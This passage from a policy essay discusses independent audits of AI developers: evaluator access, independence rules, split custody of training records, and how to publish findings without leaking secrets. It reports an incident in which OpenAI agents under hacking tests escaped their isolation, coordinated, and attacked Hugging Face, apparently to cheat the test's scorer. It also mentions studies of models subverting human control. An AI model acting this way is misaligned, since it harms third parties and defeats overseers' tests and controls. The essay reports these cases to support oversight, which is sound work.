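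OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under rules that cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. Reinforcement learning tasks and grading rules would help answer that question, but Apollo has only "scoped" access.

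NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. Limited access is a sensible way to start for the sake of secrecy. The dispute over what evaluators may publish is harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) says both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to control what evaluators publish.

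Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation. Companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that former employees make good evaluators.

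AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly banning control by one. The Forum could close these gaps by adding a few questions to a form. He also objects that evaluators want to be invited back, a problem that is much harder to address while developers choose who evaluates them.

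### Assurance levels, clean rooms and clean teams

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Training information the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about its training | Any deliberate concealment |
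| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and subsets of the data | Undeclared training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The training data and detailed logs, with cryptographic evidence | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of cheating |

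In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 and recommended it for the leading companies. The two higher levels might follow in 2027 with enough investment. AAL-2 would be enough to check whether a sample of reinforcement learning tasks matches the developer's description, but not to find a few poisoned documents.

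The independence rules also get stricter at each level. Lead auditors should never own shares in the company they audit. From AAL-2, audit firms need cooling-off periods for staff who move to or from developers, and they should not rely on one client for too much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent, which may be unrealistic with so few frontier developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but admit there is little evidence on which works best.

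Two methods for protecting secrets come from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space where people can analyse sensitive files. A clean team is a group that may see the files but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. When two competitors plan a merger, for example, a clean team can study both companies' prices and tell the managers only how much the merger would save.

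A clean team could also investigate whether one AI developer copied another's model, which is difficult to do in an ordinary search room. The team would compare one developer's outputs with the other's dataset and report only the matches. Neither developer's engineers would see the other's files. The method works only if team members do not join either company soon afterwards.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. But they also want someone to supervise the auditors, and suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit American public companies.

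### How KPMG got the secret inspection lists

The PCAOB had a serious leak of its own. Each year it chooses some of an accounting firm's audits to inspect, and it keeps the list secret until shortly before the inspections so that the firm can't tidy up those files first.

KPMG badly needed better inspection results, because inspectors had found serious faults in about half of its audits they examined in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. Sweet took confidential files with him, and within days his new bosses asked him which audits the inspectors had chosen. Prosecutors said that one of those bosses, David Middendorf, told Sweet to remember where his paycheck came from.

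Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, joined KPMG that summer. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, gave her confidential lists of the audits chosen for inspection in 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff secretly reviewed the audits on the 2016 list again and improved the paperwork. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner was told that one of her audits would be inspected and reported the tip. The firm then informed the regulators and dismissed those involved.

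In 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and another about staff cheating on training exams.

The courts threw out Middendorf's and Wada's convictions in 2023. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors had treated the lists as the PCAOB's property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that officials who closed bridge lanes to punish a mayor had misused regulatory power but had not tried to obtain property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to leaked plans for medical payment rates and held that a regulator's confidential plans were not its property. Prosecutors accepted that this reasoning undermined the KPMG case.

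A leaked data mix would be different, because it is the developer's trade secret, and stealing trade secrets is a separate crime. But a custodian also has its own secrets, such as which datasets it plans to search or which test questions it will use. A developer that learned these could clean up the relevant files in advance. A law on training records should therefore make it a crime to leak the custodian's secrets, whether or not they count as property.

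The PCAOB also shows that secure funding doesn't guarantee independence. Public companies and brokers fund it through a levy, so no accounting firm can threaten its budget. But the SEC appoints its board members and can dismiss them. The SEC removed one chair in 2021, and another resigned in 2025 at the SEC chairman's request.

### The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment

The UK has tried an arrangement in which the inspected company paid the inspectors but the government supervised them. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in equipment it sold to British phone companies. Huawei employed the staff, who needed high-level UK security clearances.

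A parliamentary committee criticised this in 2013 as self-policing. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the leading role in appointing the centre's senior staff. In 2014 it created an oversight board with a senior GCHQ official as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and members from government departments and phone companies. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

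The board's reports were blunt. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 it reported no material progress on the faults it had already raised. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, across four versions.

The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but for most products they could not confirm that this code had produced the software running in British networks. An inspector who can't link a dataset to the finished AI model has the same problem.

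In July 2020 the government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and told them to remove any they had already installed by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers and made its future products harder to check.

Huawei's funding of the centre does not seem to have made its reports less critical, probably because the government chose the senior staff and could bar the company from the market. An evaluator that a developer hires under the White House Accord would have neither advantage. No leak of Huawei's code from the centre is publicly known. Still, Huawei had to accept supervision by an intelligence agency that could have used any flaws in the code to spy. A developer might refuse a similar arrangement unless a purpose limit covered that agency too.

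### Cooling-off periods and rival clients

A cooling-off period bars someone who has seen a company's secrets from joining its competitors for a fixed time. If a secret loses half its value each year, a one-year ban leaves half the value at risk and a three-year ban leaves an eighth. But a long ban would discourage experts from becoming auditors. Paying them during the ban would help, but matching AI companies' salaries would be expensive.

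Bans on evaluators joining a developer's rivals may also need new legislation. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, voids most non-compete clauses. A contract can still forbid an evaluator from revealing secrets, but it may not be able to stop the evaluator from joining a rival.

A cooling-off period would have made Sweet much less useful to KPMG, because an inspection list is worth little after the inspections, but it would not have stopped Wada, who leaked the lists while still working for the regulator. A custodian also needs to limit who can open its most valuable files and require staff to report job talks with the companies they inspect. Anyone in such talks should immediately lose access to those companies' files.

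Banning evaluators from working for rival developers would be disruptive. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a ban would force it to choose between them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred full-time specialists. A ban would also prevent the comparisons between developers that a shared custodian makes possible. Large accounting firms often audit competitors by using separate teams. An AI evaluator could do the same, and let a small clean team see more than one developer's records when a question requires it.

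### Log reviews, breach notices and liability

Outsiders can't watch a custodian every day, but a reviewer who works for neither the custodian nor the developers could check its logs. Each time someone opens a file, the log should record an approval number, and software can flag any entry without one. The reviewer would then take a random sample of the approved entries and interview the people who opened the files to check that their stated reasons for doing so were true. Each developer could receive the results for its own files without learning anything about its rivals' files.

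A breach notice gives a developer time to respond, for instance by changing its filters before an attacker can exploit them. The US cybersecurity agency took five months to warn chemical plants about its 2024 breach, and a warning that late would be much less useful. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, but its section on verifiers sets no deadline for reporting a theft from a verifier.

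Liability works only if the custodian can pay. A small nonprofit that leaked a €2 billion secret would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the developer. Insurance helps a little. If a custodian bought €50 million of cover and had a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, the insurer would have to charge at least €1 million a year to break even. That is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and the policy would cover only 2.5 per cent of the €2 billion loss. The main benefit of insurance might be that the insurer inspects the custodian's security before setting the price.

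Leaks of a data mix are hard to trace, so a contract could set a fixed payment for each time someone opens a file without approval, even if no one can show harm.

Brundage and colleagues warn that too much liability would drive auditors away from the riskiest models. They favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from nearly all claims over disasters that a model causes. That protection does not appear to cover leaked trade secrets. The distinction is sensible because an honest auditor can fail to predict a disaster but has much more control over who reads its files.

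### Dividing the records, the keys and the approval

Even an honest and well-insured custodian could come under pressure from a minister or hire the wrong person. Dividing custody between separate bodies means that one failure is less likely to expose the records. Suppose that an archive holds the encrypted records, a trustee holds the keys, and a panel led by a judge approves each use. After an incident, a safety regulator wants to read the reinforcement learning tasks behind a model:

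1. The regulator sends the panel a request that names the files, the purpose, the readers and the deadline.
2. The panel checks the request against the uses that the law permits, then signs an approval.
3. The trustee verifies the signature and sends the key for those files, and no others, to a computer in the archive's reading room.
4. The named officials read the files there. Someone checks their notes for unrelated secrets, and the computer erases the key.
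5. The archive, trustee and panel each keep a log. An outside reviewer compares the three and investigates any file that someone opened without an approval.

To steal the records, a hacker or dishonest employee would have to defeat both the archive and the trustee. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that both occur is

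0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

The drawback is delay, because a request stalls if any one of the three bodies is unable or unwilling to act. If each is available 95 per cent of the time, all three are available at once only 86 per cent of the time. Shamir's method could split each key among three trustees so that any two could rebuild it, which would raise both figures.

| Invented case | Chance in a year that thieves can read the records | Chance that a request can go ahead |
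|---|---|---|
| One custodian does everything | 5% | 95% |
| Archive, one trustee and approval panel | 0.25% | 86% |
| Archive, three trustees (any two are enough) and approval panel | 0.04% | 90% |

These figures are too optimistic because the bodies would not be fully independent. They might use the same security software or answer to the same government. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a single event defeats all of them, the risk of theft rises to about 1.2 per cent with one trustee and 1.0 per cent with three. Adding trustees would then do little to reduce the risk. It would be better to give the bodies different software suppliers, separate budgets, and leaders appointed and dismissed by different authorities.

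When the US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993, it made the mistake of dividing custody between two agencies in the executive branch. The chip encrypted phone calls, and each agency held half of every chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. Critics saw little real division between the two agencies. A researcher also found a way to use the encryption while defeating the police access, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

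A weak approval panel could undermine the design even without a breach. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, though its defenders say it made the government change many requests before approving them. Like that court, a panel for training records would hear mostly from one side, the regulator, so it should have its own technical adviser and should let the developer respond unless secrecy is essential.

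The opposite danger is that the panel takes weeks to decide while a dangerous model stays in use. An emergency rule could let the regulator read named files for 48 hours and justify doing so to the panel afterwards. Officials would be tempted to declare emergencies too often, so the rule should expire unless the legislature renews it, and the panel should publish how often the regulator uses it.

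## Publishing findings without revealing the records

Outsiders can't tell whether a custodian or its approval panel does a good job unless one of them publishes something. Customers and rival developers also need published findings. If a custodian finds that a developer's virology filter doesn't work and tells only that developer, customers can't switch to a safer model and rivals won't think to check their own filters. But there are so few frontier developers that almost any published figure reveals something about one of them.

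Suppose a custodian announces that synthetic data makes up an average of 20 per cent of the training data at four developers. A fifth developer then joins the scheme, and the next announcement puts the average at 24 per cent. The first four shares add up to 4 × 20 = 80, and all five add up to 5 × 24 = 120. If the first four developers haven't changed their data, the fifth developer's share must be 40 per cent. A rival could work this out from the two announcements, even though neither reveals it alone.

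### Group sizes, rounding and delay

Statistical agencies often refuse to publish a figure that covers too few companies. The minimum has to be at least three, because in a group of two each company could subtract its own share and learn the other's. But a minimum of four would have allowed both announcements in the example, even though their groups differ by a single developer. The custodian also has to compare each new group with the groups it has already published. It could leave out the newcomer until three more developers join, but that might take years.

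A published total can reveal one company's figure when that company is much larger than the rest. Suppose five developers used 17 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which the largest used 10 trillion, the second largest 6 trillion and the other three 1 trillion between them. The second largest can subtract its own 6 trillion from the total and estimate that the largest used 11 trillion, which is only 10 per cent too high. Agencies test for this before releasing a table.

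Rounding makes the subtraction less exact:

| Averages rounded to | First average | Second average | Possible share for the fifth developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Nearest 1 point | 20% | 24% | 35.5% to 44.5% |
| Nearest 5 points | 20% | 25% | 22.5% to 67.5% |
| Nearest 10 points | 20% | 20% | 0% to 65% |

The coarsest rounding hides nearly everything about the newcomer, but it also hides the rise in the average, which was the news.

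Regulators can also delay publication, so that rivals learn a figure only after it has lost most of its value. The US Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrow from its emergency lending window about two years after the loans. If a training secret loses half its value each year, a two-year delay protects three-quarters of it. This would suit statistics about synthetic data, but it would be a bad way to report a filter's miss rate, because few people might still be using the model by the time the rate was published.

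### Why noise needs a crowd

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, protects individual records by adding random noise to published statistics. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. It limits how much any one record can affect what the public sees. If *x* and *y* are any two possible values of one developer's share, and everyone else's data stay the same, then for every possible published result

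probability of the result if the share is *x* ≤ *e*ᵋ × probability of the result if the share is *y*.

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the custodian chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, no published figure can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one value of the developer's share as under another, so a rival can't learn much from the figure.

The amount of noise depends on how far one developer could move the average. A share can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so one of *n* developers can move the average by up to 100/*n* percentage points. The standard method then adds noise with an average size of

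100 / (*n* × ε) percentage points.

With ε = 1, that is 0.02 points for 5,000 companies, which nobody would notice, but 20 points for five developers. If the true average were 24 per cent, the custodian might publish 4 or 44 per cent, neither of which would be useful.

Setting ε at 5 would cut the typical error to 4 points, but a result could then be 148 times as likely under one value of a developer's share as under another, which is weak privacy protection. Privacy losses also add up across announcements, so five with ε = 1 together give the same guarantee as one with ε = 5.

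Because there are so few developers, a custodian would do better to publish fewer numbers and more judgements, such as whether every developer's virology filter met a fixed standard.

### Pass marks, opinions and two-part reports

A pass-or-fail result against a fixed threshold reveals very little about a developer. But if the custodian kept changing the threshold, seven results would be enough to find a share to the nearest percentage point, because they can distinguish 128 possibilities.

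A pass mark's main weakness is that it hides near misses. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the evidence supported.

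Financial auditors express doubts about a company's accounts through a graded opinion. The auditor accepts the accounts in an unqualified opinion, accepts them apart from a stated problem in a qualified one, and rejects them in an adverse one. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion. AI auditors should copy the disclaimer in particular, because it would warn the public that a developer had withheld important records but would not reveal their contents.

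The PCAOB, the audit regulator whose secret inspection lists were leaked to KPMG, publishes part of its report on an accounting firm. That part describes faults in particular audits but does not name the companies audited. The other part criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its staff. By law, those criticisms stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

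| Form of report | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the developer met a fixed standard | Hides near misses |
| Graded opinion | How satisfied the auditor was, and whether it saw enough | Readers have to trust the auditor's judgement |
| Redacted report | Findings, methods and some of the evidence | The developer may remove the evidence that matters most |
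| PCAOB report | Faults in particular audits, and quality control problems that the firm did not fix in time | Serious problems can stay secret for years |

The PCAOB's rule gives firms a good reason to fix their problems quickly, but when a firm doesn't, the public can wait years to find out. In October 2011, the PCAOB released criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had issued in May 2008.

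An AI custodian could use the same incentive with a shorter deadline. For example, a developer might get 60 days to fix a weak process for checking its data suppliers before the custodian published the criticism. This grace period should not apply to a fault that makes a model dangerous now.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The best-known redacted report on an AI incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that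 they could cheat it.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on these terms:

- They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits.
- They answered seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.
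- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work.
- METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. After the team asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, so their private drafts led to a better investigation.

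The redactions were fairly modest. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let the team publish 30 of these. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also had part of one agent's name replaced with "[big]" to protect its intellectual property. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted.

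The narrow scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. The published report describes in detail what the agents did, but the investigators could not examine whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR values narrow early investigations because they give the public basic facts sooner. For a thorough investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

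The researchers also admitted that they had an incentive to be gentle, because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

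### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

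The companies feared that published findings would expose trade secrets and that evaluators working on their premises would take information to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

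*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. Its usual practice is to redact confidential details and let evaluators tell readers when the cuts are large.

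On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR evaluators could do so without a company veto. The results could still be redacted, as they were in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The terms of METR's other work in 2026 varied widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI starting to run without human permission. METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

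| METR's work | The developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Could redact or anonymise its information, or leave silently, but not approve the report | METR left out some supporting details without a specific note |
| Hugging Face investigation | Could redact any non-public information | OpenAI limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty |
| Mythos 5.1 summary | Could review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
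| Review of the misalignment section | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, only minor changes |
| November research assessment | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, over which it had a full veto, but made extensive redactions to the November team's findings even though it had no such veto. The November team's deeper access probably explains this. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review on a single internal document, whereas the November team saw much more of what rivals would want to know. An evaluator that gains deeper access should therefore expect more arguments over what it can publish, even if its contract is better.

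METR let companies withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without disclosure, which is a more worrying concession. If a company could leave after seeing an unfavourable draft, readers would never learn that it had taken part. METR did this to persuade companies to join a pilot, and it also tried not to invite comparisons between them. A permanent scheme should at least publish a list of participants at the start.

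### The public accountability objection

Critics of confidential custody worry that it lets a small group of experts and officials judge AI companies in place of the public. A developer can say that an independent body has seen everything, and outsiders have to trust that body.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing evidence as well as conclusions. Cotra worked on the Hugging Face investigation but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's overall verdict depends on debatable scientific judgements. Published evidence lets other scientists make their own judgements and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. It also helps competing developers learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately for social and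 legal reasons.

In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted research assessment. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something was not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

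Byrne's distinction is good, but Anthropic has reason to be cautious. A committee of politicians is not set up to protect industrial secrets, and parliamentary privilege protects members who reveal them in debate. Anthropic could instead let a few committee members and a technical adviser read the full text in a secure room, without taking copies. They could then tell the public whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

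The best reply to the objection is that without confidential access, nobody outside the company would learn some facts. The public knows from METR's assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic would very likely have withheld the data behind that estimate if METR had insisted on publishing all of it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly, and that METR conducted the only external investigation.

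That reply works only if confidential access adds to what the public already gets. For instance, a regulator that receives a developer's exact data mix should not excuse the developer from publishing its training data summary. The reply is also weaker when the developer chooses who gets access. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

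### A neutral referee for redactions

In most of these arrangements the developer decides what counts as its secret, and the evaluator can at best tell readers that something important is missing. Giving the decision to the evaluator would create the opposite problem, because it gets credit for an informative report and doesn't bear the cost of a leak. A referee whom neither side employs could settle their disputes:

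1. The custodian sends the developer a draft. The developer has ten working days to mark any passage it wants removed, say who could use the information and how, and suggest safer wording.
2. The custodian accepts the change or offers another, such as a range instead of an exact figure.
3. If they still disagree, the referee reads the disputed passage and the evidence behind it, and decides within five working days.
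4. The custodian publishes the report. It marks every gap, describes the kind of information removed and states whether a conclusion depends on it.
5. Each redaction expires after two years unless the developer shows that the information is still valuable.

The referee would ask whether the passage would tell a rival anything useful that the rival could not already work out, and whether readers need it to judge the finding. Often a small change would satisfy both sides. Suppose a draft said, "The filter missed 5 per cent of virology documents, mostly in the synthetic text that makes up 23 per cent of the mix." The referee could delete the 23 per cent figure, which is valuable to rivals, and keep the miss rate, which matters to the public.

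Some information, such as a list of the virology topics that the filter missed, should stay out of the report even if it has no commercial value. The referee should treat danger to the public as a separate ground for redaction, so that readers can see whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

The European Commission already uses a similar referee in competition cases. A hearing officer from outside the investigating team decides disputes over what is confidential, but still works for the Commission. An AI referee would be more neutral if a court appointed them and a levy on all developers paid their salary. The referee would also need a technical adviser with no recent ties to an AI company, who might be hard to find.

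A referee is one more person who could leak a secret, but would see only the disputed passages. A developer might also try to delay an embarrassing report by disputing every page. To discourage this, the custodian could publish the undisputed text on schedule and charge the developer for each claim that the referee rejects.

Sometimes even describing a gap would reveal the secret. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for this reason. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If even an entry in such a table would reveal too much, the referee could read the missing passage and certify whether it supports the published conclusion.
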